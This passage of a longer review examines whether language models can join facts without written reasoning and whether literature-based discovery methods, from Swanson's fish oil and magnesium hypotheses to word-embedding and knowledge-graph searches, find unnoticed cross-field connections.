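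One possible cause was where the network stored each fact. Information passes through a network's layers once, from first to last. If the network stores birthplaces in earlier layers than marriages, it can no longer look up where Hay was born by the time it has identified Hay. But if this were the only cause, the models should have scored around 50%, because facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order, by training earlier layers on the marriages and later ones on the birthplaces, and the model still failed. A version with extra training to identify the spouse internally also failed.

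The results were better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Models could also join an invented fact to a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across many such tests, it was right about 20% of the time without writing out its reasoning. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts it needed, which limited its score.

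Balesni and colleagues observe that models combine facts more easily when people have already placed them side by side. This is a problem for cross-field integration, where the valuable cases are those in which nobody has done so. The researchers also caution that models may handle facts added in brief extra training differently from facts learned in their main training. Their results with one real fact suggest that this caution is justified.

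In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason for the failures. They trained a small model from scratch on symbols that stood for entities and relations. Some facts appeared both alone and in two-hop training examples, while others appeared only alone. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples. With longer training, it could do this even if the first fact had appeared only alone. But if the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

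They looked inside the model and found that its lower layers identified the middle term correctly in every case, so the errors arose in the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up a second fact about a middle term, except for facts that the two-hop examples have covered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by making the upper layers share their parameters with the lower ones and passing the information through twice, so that the parameters used to look up the first fact could also look up the second. Chain of thought has a similar effect, since the model outputs the middle term and then processes it as new input.

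If large models work like this small one, facts that nobody has built on before will be the hardest for them to build on without writing out their reasoning. A forgotten finding in a specialist journal may well be such a fact.

Large models have nevertheless become much better at joining facts without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%. On two-step questions, GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right. At four steps, every model scored at or near chance.

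Some of the improvement came from Greenblatt adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more computation but no more information. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on the two-step questions. Greenblatt needed a workaround to suppress that model's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its score.

The trend is still hard to dismiss, and it contradicts the 2024 impression that larger models would not get better at the second step. But atomic numbers and Oscar winners appear in many documents and contexts. A result mentioned in only three papers, in one field's terminology, is likely to be much harder to use in this way.

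### Inferring what no document states

Two-hop questions depend on facts that somebody wrote down, but other questions require the model to infer a fact that none of its sources contains. For example, the agronomist has seen yields without fertiliser and the engineer has seen yields without water, but neither has seen a field that lacks both. The model has to infer that field's yield from their separate observations.

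Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can combine facts from separate training statements. They gave GPT-3.5 extra training on thousands of statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unknown one called City 50337. They left out known cities within 2,000 km, because a short distance would have given the location away. No single statement identified the unknown city, but together they implied that it was Paris. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without repeating the distances or letting it reason in writing. Across five such hidden cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the typical food of the hidden city's country from the foods of neighbouring countries.

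In another task, the researchers trained each model on the results of individual tosses of a biased coin, then checked whether it could tell if the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the model had to combine evidence from many documents. The models' direct answers weren't very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to "80%" than the others did, which let the researchers classify 22 of 24 models correctly.

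These experiments are good evidence that a model can pool observations through training, which it can't do if it learns only from people's final judgments. In the example of the two specialists who each hold one piece of evidence and each consider a hypothesis 40% likely, a model that had learned from both specialists' observations could in principle judge the hypothesis 80% likely.

The tasks were easier than science in one important way, though. Every observation about Paris carried the label "City 50337", so the model could connect them by name, whereas two scientific fields may describe the same thing in different words. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues included one task without such a label, in which a model had to work out which two mathematical functions had produced its training data. It did better than chance but poorly overall. Models could also combine functions they had learned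 separately, but only weakly. They beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting functions.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues called the ability unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now far behind the best ones, so it would be unwise to treat the 2024 scores as a limit.

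### Joining facts when nobody asks

In all the two-hop experiments, as in the film example, the question specifies which facts to join. Even the question about City 50337 specifies which unknown to identify. Swanson, by contrast, linked magnesium to migraine without anyone asking him whether they were related.

The 25,000 entities in the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues form about 312 million pairs to ask about. Nothing in that world makes one pair more interesting than another, so an experiment there can't test research taste. Its conclusions also follow with certainty. If a model knows who the screenwriter is and which award that person won, it knows the screenwriter's award. In medicine, learning that A influences B and B influences C only gives a scientist a reason to run a trial to test whether A influences C.

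In an intermediate case, someone poses a problem but doesn't know which facts will solve it. A model asked what might prevent migraine has to come up with magnesium by itself, but the question specifies where the chain of facts should end. Much research is like this, and it requires more than the two-hop experiments test but less than Swanson did.

### The argument from missing discoveries

Some people have tried to answer this from the public record, arguing that if models could connect facts unprompted, they would already have made discoveries. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom,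 and see a possible cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes him in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution.

In 2023, Tabarrok quipped that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure, and noted that Patel had reported no good answers to the question.

The comparison with a person is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever memorised the whole of medicine and so we don't know how readily such a person would notice connections. People often go for years without connecting two things they know well. The lack of announcements is also imperfect evidence, since AI companies may well be making discoveries they don't disclose, as *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out. Still, tens of millions of people were using chatbots for serious work by then, so it was reasonable to expect at least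 a few clear examples of discoveries.

Several writers tried to explain why there were so few. Riley Goodside, quoted on Simon Willison's blog in December 2024, suggested that models don't think as they read. A person can be struck by an idea halfway through a book, but a model can have one only later, when somebody runs it. This is a little too strong, because in the City 50337 experiment training alone produced an inference that no document stated. But knowing where the city was helped the model predict the distances during training. An idea linking magnesium to migraine wouldn't help in this way if no paper mentioned both, so ordinary training does little to make a model form it.

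In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats Patel's question as a puzzle and proposes two explanations. One is that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares this to amnesia, and knows of no amnesiac who has produced a major new idea. The other is that people's minds wander and keep making connections while they rest or do something else, whereas a model does nothing until it receives a prompt.

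Gwern's remedy is a background program that picks two random concepts from a store, asks a model to find a non-obvious connection between them, and asks a second model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go back into the store for use in later combinations. The scheme relies on ideas being generally easier to judge than to generate. Because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, Gwern guesses that this "daydreaming tax" could make a model up to about 20 times as expensive to use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

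Judging the ideas may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 300 of the 312 million pairs in a store of 25,000 concepts are valuable. If the second model accepts all 300 and rejects 99% of the rest, it will also accept about 3.1 million worthless ideas, or roughly 10,000 for every good one. A daydreaming program therefore needs very good research taste, which it is unlikely to learn by imitating reviewers.

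In a LessWrong discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one commenter thought models had probably produced at least some insights. The commenter suggested asking instead whether any method can get a model to generate and recognise genuine insights by itself, at least as often as human scientists do. This is a better question than Patel's because a single lucky example can't settle it.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, offered another explanation in his June 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece has to fit what came before. If the text so far is about number theory, a jump to nuclear physics is an unlikely continuation, even if it might be fruitful. Sanderson described the model as a "slave to your context" and asked what in its training would ever reward such a jump.

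As an example of what could be lost, he described how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery mentioned a formula from his work on the Riemann zeta function to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model that knows both subjects shouldn't need a chance conversation to see the resemblance. Sanderson suggested that developers could create such encounters deliberately by giving several copies of a model different contexts and comparing what they come up with.

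Patel replied that the way a model generates text matters less than what its training rewards. Coding agents have learned to stop and search a whole codebase, he said, because doing so helped them complete their tasks. He guessed that AI companies were doing something similar in mathematics, with problems that mathematicians had designed to require two fields. A model that is rewarded for solving such problems will learn to connect the fields, even if it was unlikely to do so at first.

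This seems a good answer to Sanderson's objection, because outcome training favours whatever works, which can include a link that few people would write down. However, as Patel explained elsewhere in the conversation, this kind of training needs a result that a computer can check and a task that a model can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but a clinical trial of magnesium meets neither. Such training also begins with a problem that somebody has chosen, so it can teach a model to find links that nobody has named, but not to notice new questions.

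By the time of this conversation, Patel accepted that AI had made the kind of connection he had originally asked for when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. He admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost" by now asking for more. In 2023 and early 2025, the absence of discoveries was a fair reason to doubt that models could connect ideas, but it no longer is.

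That result belongs to the intermediate case, though, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before. Patel proposed two harder tests: whether a model can pose interesting problems, and whether it can devise concepts that unify fields or create new ones. Sanderson doubted that anyone could turn these into a scored benchmark. He expected the evidence to come from mathematicians who say that a conversation with a model helped them decide what to work on.

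## Historical cases: Swanson's discoveries from the medical literature

Long before language models existed, Don Swanson looked for new medical hypotheses by reading papers that nobody seemed to have read together. According to *Remembering Don Swanson* (Basu, 2020), he had a doctorate in theoretical physics rather than medicine, and worked as a physicist until 1963, when he became a professor and dean at the University of Chicago's library school. He never had a laboratory, so his ideas had to come mostly from published work.

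### Why knowledge might go undiscovered

Swanson presented the idea in a 1986 essay, "Undiscovered Public Knowledge". He borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's view that published knowledge exists apart from anyone's mind and can have consequences that nobody has noticed. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, reviewed the first ten years of this work and explained that such consequences should be common because, as science splits into more specialties, the number of possible links between them grows much faster than the number of specialties. For example, 100 specialties form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500.

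Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five forms that this hidden knowledge can take:

- A refutation or qualification of a hypothesis that its supporters haven't seen. For example, some studies suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser found separate evidence that it might worsen patients' thinking, and alerted neuroscientists.
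- A conclusion that follows from two or more published premises, but that nobody has drawn.
- Many weak, independent tests that are convincing only when someone puts them together. Several doctors might each describe one patient with a similar outcome, as Smalheiser and colleagues point out, in circumstances too different for a standard meta-analysis.
- A solution to a similar problem in another field.
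- A correlation between factors that nobody has compared.

Most later research has focused on undrawn conclusions because Swanson gave a simple method for finding them, now called the ABC model. One group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and no paper links A to C. Someone who reads both groups can then propose that A affects C.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict so strongly that blood briefly stops flowing. Researchers who studied the disease had reported that patients' blood was abnormally viscous, that their platelets clumped together too easily and that their blood vessels overreacted. Researchers who studied dietary fish oil had reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, one of its main fatty acids, made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to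 clump and vessels less prone to constrict. In the ABC model, fish oil is A, the changes in blood and blood vessels are B and Raynaud's syndrome is C. Swanson predicted that fish oil would help Raynaud's patients.

He then had to check that nobody had already made the connection. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 articles on how similar blood changes might help in Raynaud's. He looked for articles in one group that cited the other, and for articles elsewhere that cited both groups together (co-citation), and found no sign of the link. Swanson (1989) explained in *Response*, a letter to the same journal, that he would discard a connection if the two literatures had often been cited together, because the people citing them would almost certainly have noticed it. A lack of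 co-citations therefore suggests that a hypothesis is new, but is not evidence that it is true.

Swanson was replying to Small and Garfield (1989) in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. They thought he had looked for too short a path between two groups of papers, and that a third group, on blood in general, might connect them through several steps. They had seen this happen in research on AIDS and on a human leukaemia virus, where two clusters of papers a few co-citation links apart merged once scientists discovered a causal connection. They accepted that allowing longer paths would greatly increase the number of hypotheses to check.

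The first clinical test soon followed in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989). The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or assessors knowing which. They cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (p = 0.04).

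Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. At the start, cold triggered attacks in 11 of these patients in the fish oil group and 9 in the olive oil group. At a later visit, it no longer did so in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which is often used for groups this small, gives about 0.16 from the counts alone, so chance could easily explain the difference.

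Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in a letter titled *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*. The trial supports his prediction, but one trial with 32 patients cannot settle whether a treatment works. It is also unclear whether Swanson's earlier paper inspired the trial. DiGiacomo and colleagues said they ran it because omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to a poor blood supply. This is close to Swanson's argument, but doctors who treated the disease could easily have thought of it themselves. If DiGiacomo's team did, Swanson's reasoning was sound, but specialists would have reached the same conclusion within about two years without him.

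Later researchers tested a related part of the chain on many more people. *Effect of Fish Oil Supplementation on Fasting Vascular Endothelial Function in Humans* (Xin, Wei and Li, 2012) pooled 16 reports of randomised trials with 1,385 participants. Fish oil improved flow-mediated dilation (how much an artery widens when more blood flows through it) by an average of 1.49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.50), although the estimate varied with study quality. This makes it more plausible that fish oil affects blood vessels, but it is little evidence of an effect in Raynaud's patients in particular.

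### Magnesium, migraine and arginine

In 1988, Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency. Some were closer to a causal explanation than others. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of reduced activity across the surface of the brain that may play a part in migraine. This suggests how magnesium might prevent an attack. Another connection was that scientists had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which other researchers had associated with migraine. This only shows that magnesium deficiency, epilepsy and migraine tend to occur together.

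By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than 12 research groups that had reported magnesium deficiency in migraine patients or improvement in patients who took supplements. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders* (2018) describes studies that found less magnesium in the blood, saliva and spinal fluid of people with migraine, both during and between attacks. But low magnesium in patients doesn't show that taking more will help them. People also tend to join trials when their attacks are at their worst, and many would improve without supplements, so the important evidence comes from comparisons with a placebo.

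Two such trials in 1996 had different results. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients either 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, attacks were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment in the magnesium group and 15.8% less frequent in the placebo group. Pfaffenrath and colleagues used a somewhat lower dose and a different form of magnesium, and counted how many patients had attacks that were at least 50% milder or shorter. This happened in 10 of 35 patients on magnesium and 10 of 34 on placebo. The second trial showed no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't directly contradict the first because the two differed in both dose and outcome measure.

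*Current Experience in Testing Mitochondrial Nutrients in Disorders Featuring Oxidative Stress* summarises a later trial that compared magnesium, the nutrient carnitine and a combination of the two against a control group. Migraine improved in all the groups, and no treatment was clearly better than the others, so it is hard to credit magnesium in particular. An American guideline in 2012 rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, and a systematic review by von Luckner and Riederer in 2018 rated it "possibly effective". Swanson's prediction has held up reasonably well, but describing it simply as confirmed overstates the evidence.

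The third case, from 1990, concerned arginine, an amino acid, and somatomedin C, a hormone with several beneficial effects. Swanson found five physiological connections between them. For instance, infused arginine stimulates the release of growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C in the blood. He inferred that people might raise their somatomedin C by taking arginine by mouth. This assumes that arginine acts the same way when swallowed, which the published links did not cover. Six years later, Swanson and Smalheiser reported that the idea had led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial, but gave no result.

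### Some doctors already knew

According to *The promise of connected science*, the magnesium hypothesis surprised scientists who studied migraine. It may have surprised most of them, but a few had already tried the treatment. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes the earlier reports. In 1967, a doctor named Simon wrote six sentences in a book on the pharmacology of magnesium, claiming to have stopped migraine attacks by injecting magnesium glutamate. In 1973, Vosgerau reported the same success in ten patients. Vosgerau's article, in a German journal, had both "migraine" and "magnesium" in its title, but other scientists cited it only twice in the next fifteen years.

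Swanson himself discussed these reports in his 1988 paper, along with two from 1985, one by Altura and one by Jain and colleagues. Before then, the articles by Vosgerau, Altura and Jain had been cited twice in total. Over the next ten years they were cited about 57 times, and all but two of the citing papers also cited Swanson. He seems to have drawn attention back to the earlier work, perhaps because his eleven connections gave reasons why the treatment might work.

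The idea that magnesium treats migraine was already in print, so a model trained on the medical literature of 1987 could have produced it by repeating Vosgerau. That is closer to skill selection than to skill generalization. Finding a forgotten specialist's answer can be just as valuable to patients as finding a new one, but the fish oil and Raynaud's case is the better example of a conclusion that nobody had published.

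Doctors may also have known things that they never wrote down. Swanson and Smalheiser replied that what people privately know must remain conjecture, and that they were concerned only with the public record. This is a fair definition of their subject, and an unpublished connection that a few doctors know is of little use to everyone else. But limiting the subject this way weakens the claim that Swanson outdid the specialists, because a search of the record can show only that they had not published the idea.

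### Who chose the cases, and what happened to the failures

Swanson chose topics that affected him personally. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* notes that he had Raynaud's syndrome and frequent migraines. He was also a keen runner with an irregular heartbeat, and in 2006 he proposed that endurance sport raises the risk of atrial fibrillation through inflammation. Later research supported this too. Citing work by Kostoff and colleagues, the essay concludes that Swanson's procedure is best seen as a way to gather evidence for a guess someone has already made.

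Swanson started from a disease he had himself and looked for something that might treat it. This is a legitimate way to start, and Swanson and Smalheiser's own description of their method begins with a person choosing a problem. But it made his task easier than people often suppose, because he knew where the chain of reasoning should end and probably did not have to notice unprompted that two subjects were related. His experience as a patient may also have helped him judge which links were worth following.

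Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognising a meaningful connection requires a high level of subject expertise, and they designed their search software, Arrowsmith, to help people see connections. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a mechanical rule made these discoveries, but much weaker against Swanson's claim that the connections existed.

A more serious problem is that Swanson published only the guesses he kept. In his 1989 letter, he recommended starting with many guesses and discarding the bad ones afterwards. This is a sensible way to work, but nobody knows how many guesses he discarded or why. Some would have been already known, others medically implausible, and a few may have been right.

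Few cases have been published despite decades of work. Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven by 1996. Besides the three above and the warning about indomethacin, they linked magnesium to neurological disease, oestrogen to Alzheimer's disease, and enzymes called phospholipases to sleep. Smalheiser and colleagues later counted roughly 25 specific hypotheses from all the main groups in the field, some of which experiments had confirmed. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) concludes that discoveries that lead to clinical trials, approved drugs or basic advances remain rare. This may be because there is little to find, or because few scientists have used these methods or tested the hypotheses they produced.

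### A affects B, B affects C

A conclusion may be false even if every published finding in the chain of reasoning is correct. Fish oil lowers blood viscosity, and researchers have found high viscosity in Raynaud's patients, but high viscosity might be a side effect of the disease, so lowering it would not reduce the attacks. The effect of fish oil might also be too small to matter, or occur only in people whose blood was already normal. Fish oil could even make the disease worse through a mechanism that neither literature covers.

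Correlations show how little a chain guarantees. If A and B have a correlation of $r_{AB}$, and B and C have a correlation of $r_{BC}$, then the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If both known correlations are 0.6, which would be high for medicine, the correlation between A and C could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. A and C could be perfectly correlated, uncorrelated, or weakly negatively correlated.

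Swanson and Smalheiser agreed that a chain proves nothing, but replied that its purpose was to draw attention to an unnoticed association that may be worth investigating. This answers the logical objection, since scientists choose most of their hypotheses on incomplete evidence. It does not show how often such chains turn out to be right, which a scientist with a limited budget needs to know.

Finding several connections strengthens the case somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eleven routes from magnesium to migraine had a 10% chance of producing a useful effect. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 69%. But several of them probably depend on the same biology, and magnesium affects so many processes that a determined reader could connect it to many diseases. The eleven routes would be more persuasive if the same search found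 fewer between, say, zinc and migraine.

The oestrogen case shows how a plausible mechanism can mislead. Studies had already associated hormone replacement with a lower rate of Alzheimer's disease when Swanson and Smalheiser suggested mechanisms that might explain this, such as oestrogen's antioxidant activity. In 2003, the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study reported on a randomised trial of 4,532 women aged 65 or older, in which 40 of those who took oestrogen with progestin developed probable dementia, compared with 21 of those who took a placebo. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from oestrogen alone or at a younger age, and Swanson and Smalheiser had only said that the mechanisms deserved investigation. But anyone who had treated the mechanisms as further evidence of protection would have become more confident in a treatment that, in this form, seems to have done harm.

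### How much hidden knowledge is there?

One good case is enough to show that separate literatures can jointly imply something useful that nobody has published, and fish oil is probably such a case. Estimating how many more exist is much harder. If Swanson and Smalheiser's seven cases were a random sample of hypotheses from the ABC model, with fish oil and magnesium as the two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 4% to 71%. The cases were far from a random sample, so even this wide range understates the uncertainty.

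Swanson came closest to a proper estimate in his 2011 paper, which he was too ill to finish. The standard index of medical terms contained 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, which form more than 300 million pairs. He drew terms at random, removed unsuitable ones, and searched for articles from 1965 to 1987 on all 846 pairs of the remaining 47 diseases and 18 substances. He found none for 789 of these pairs. Gaps between two literatures are evidently normal, so a gap doesn't in itself suggest a missed discovery.

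Swanson also looked for neglected findings like Vosgerau's, which he defined as pairs with five or fewer articles, each cited five or fewer times before 1988. His random search found five such pairs, covered by eight articles, including some on lithium and cancer. He had not yet checked what became of them, so it isn't known whether any was a real discovery.

If one in a million of the 300 million pairs were an unnoticed useful treatment, there would be about 300 to find, compared with 30,000 if the rate were one in ten thousand. Swanson could have found his few successes at either rate, because he chose where to look and did not record how often he found nothing. To distinguish between the two rates, researchers would have to fix the search method in advance and count every miss.

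## Retrospective tests: automated searches for unnoticed connections

A computer program can meet both conditions, because it applies one rule to every pair of subjects and keeps a list of everything it proposes. Researchers have written many such programs since Swanson's first papers, mostly for medicine.

### How the software searches

Users can run these programs in two ways. In closed discovery, the user names both ends of a possible link, such as fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and the program looks for middle terms that connect them. In open discovery, the user names only one end, and the program looks for both the middle terms and possible other ends. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, describe closed discovery as a way to check a hypothesis and open discovery as a way to generate one.

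In its basic form, Arrowsmith took the titles of papers on two subjects and listed the words and phrases that occurred in both sets. But a title that mentions fish oil and blood viscosity doesn't show whether fish oil makes blood thicker or thinner. People also confuse the direction of such effects. In their summary of Swanson's discovery, Kastrin and colleagues write that Raynaud's patients have unusually thin blood and that fish oil thickens it. Both claims are backwards, although together they still lead to the prediction that fish oil would help.

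Later programs extract relations, such as "magnesium inhibits spreading depression", from sentences. The widely used tool SemRep does this with hand-written rules, and a public database holds about 130 million relations that SemRep found in 37 million articles. Developers can join such relations into a knowledge graph, a network whose points are drugs, genes or diseases and whose lines are the relations between them. A hidden link is a line missing from this graph. Given "fish oil" and "treats", for example, the program ranks every disease by how plausible it is that fish oil treats it.

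Another approach turns each term into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that terms used in similar contexts have similar lists. The program can then propose a link between two terms without identifying a specific chain between them.

### Why there are too many candidates

Open discovery quickly produces more ideas than anyone can check. As a hypothetical example, suppose papers link a disease to 50 middle terms and each of those to 200 substances, which makes 10,000 chains. Many chains lead to the same substance, so suppose they reach 4,000 different substances, 500 of which already appear in papers about the disease. That leaves 3,500 candidates. If ten of them would help patients, the success rate is about 0.3%, and a pharmacologist who spent 20 minutes on each candidate would need nearly 1,200 hours to check them all.

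Real searches are often worse. One cited in Preiss (2025), *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery*, found 2,740,314 paths between 35 plant compounds and three types of diabetes. Preiss also reran four known discoveries, using only older papers that mentioned the terms involved, and counted the resulting candidates. Swanson proposed the first two discoveries, Swanson and Smalheiser the third, and a Dutch group the fourth.

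| Link to rediscover | Papers searched | Candidates, SemRep relations | Candidates, relations from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 1,472 | 99 | 33 |
| Migraine and magnesium | 4,278 | 3,693 | 1,400 |
| Alzheimer's and indomethacin | 36,096 | 151,241 | 85,412 |
| Myasthenia gravis and thalidomide | 8,891 | 3,829 | 3,590 |

The Alzheimer's search covered about 25 times as many papers as the Raynaud's search but gave over 1,500 times as many SemRep candidates, even after Preiss had removed very common terms, such as "patient", and kept only links from drugs or genes to diseases. Many of the remaining candidates are still useless, since some are so well known that nobody writes them down and others restate a known link with a synonym.

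Extraction errors add to the problem. In one evaluation, even after a correction for flaws in the test, only 55% of the relations that SemRep extracted were correct, and it found only 42% of those it should have found. If errors are independent, both links in a two-step chain will be correct 30% of the time, and the program will find 18% of the real chains. It is most likely to miss the neglected findings that make the search worthwhile, because it has one chance to extract a finding that appears in a single forgotten paper, like Vosgerau's on magnesium, and hundreds of chances to extract a relation that hundreds of papers repeat.

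### Testing a search against later papers

Developers often test a new program by checking whether it can rediscover fish oil for Raynaud's and magnesium for migraine. Preiss notes that many studies use only these two cases. Rediscovering them is weak evidence because developers know the answers and can adjust their filters until fish oil appears. They also tend to search only papers that mention the right terms, which gives away much of the answer. And finding fish oil among 99 candidates does not show that the other 98 are any good.

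In a time-sliced test, which is more demanding, researchers give the program only papers from before a chosen date and count how many of its proposals appear in later papers. The test can cover thousands of proposals at once, and it records misses as well as hits. But a true link counts as a miss if nobody has studied it yet. Some definitions of a hit also include links that scientists studied and found to be false.

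Time-sliced tests mainly measure how well a program predicts what scientists will do next. A program that proposed 50 effective treatments would score only 10% if scientists studied five of them in the next decade, while one that proposed 50 fashionable but useless treatments would score 40% if they studied 20. Predicting research is related to finding good ideas, but in cross-field work a program can easily be good at one and bad at the other, because the most valuable links may be ones that no scientist is about to look for.

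### Predicting materials from word patterns

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, ran a time-sliced test on thermoelectrics, which are materials that convert heat into electricity. They trained a small neural network called Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts. It learns to predict which words occur near a given word, and in doing so assigns each word a list of 200 numbers. For two such lists, $u$ and $v$, the researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

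$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", excluding any that had already appeared in an abstract with that word or a closely related one. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked highly because it occurred near words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also occur near "thermoelectric". These shared words are much like Swanson's middle terms.

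Tshitoyan and colleagues then trained a separate version of the model for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts from before that year, and took the top 50 candidates from each. Within five years, scientists had studied these candidates as thermoelectrics at eight times the rate of random unstudied materials, and at three times the rate of random materials with a calculated band gap, which most good thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer because any specialist would start with materials that have a band gap.

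One of the five best candidates from the 2009 version, CuGaTe₂, was among the best thermoelectrics known when another group reported it in 2012. Researchers suggested two others about eight or nine years after the program would have. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

The result was impressive for such a simple model, which had no information about chemistry beyond the words. But the abstracts all came from journals likely to cover materials, so the links were mostly within one broad field. In *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) also caution that such embeddings vary with their training text.

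### Modelling the scientists

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, made better predictions by accounting for who knew what. They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. They ignored nearly everything else in the text. A simulated walker starts at a property, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. If the walker often reaches a certain material, people who study the property have probably come across that material.

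With papers from before 2001, this method was on average twice as precise as word embeddings at predicting new materials with three energy-related properties. It was 43% more precise at predicting new uses for existing drugs across 100 diseases. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the treatments and vaccines it proposed were in clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for word embeddings. These percentages count every proposed treatment or vaccine that entered a trial, whether or not it worked.

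A walker that moved only between materials and properties still beat the word embeddings, so some of the improvement did not come from including authors. Sourati and Evans suspect that ordinary words in abstracts mostly add noise. But including authors helped most where papers on a subject were scarce. The method could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 scientists it ranked as most likely to discover new thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery within a year.

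This success is slightly discouraging, because if a program predicts discoveries well by tracking which scientists have heard of which materials, it is mostly finding things that those scientists would soon have found anyway.

Sourati and Evans therefore reversed the method to look for plausible hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to think of, which they call "alien" hypotheses. They used word embeddings to score each material's plausibility, and they also scored its distance from the relevant scientists in the network. A setting called β controlled how the two scores were combined. At 0 only plausibility counted, at −1 the program chose the materials most familiar to the scientists, and at 1 it chose the least familiar, regardless of plausibility.

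A time-sliced test would penalise such hypotheses for being unusual, so the researchers judged them by theoretical scores instead, which were available for about 45% of the properties. For thermoelectrics, they used the power factor, a component of performance that physicists can calculate from quantum mechanics. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's targets were to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. As β rose above zero, scientists later published far fewer of the proposals, but the theoretical scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. In many cases, the average proposal had a higher theoretical score than the average published discovery.

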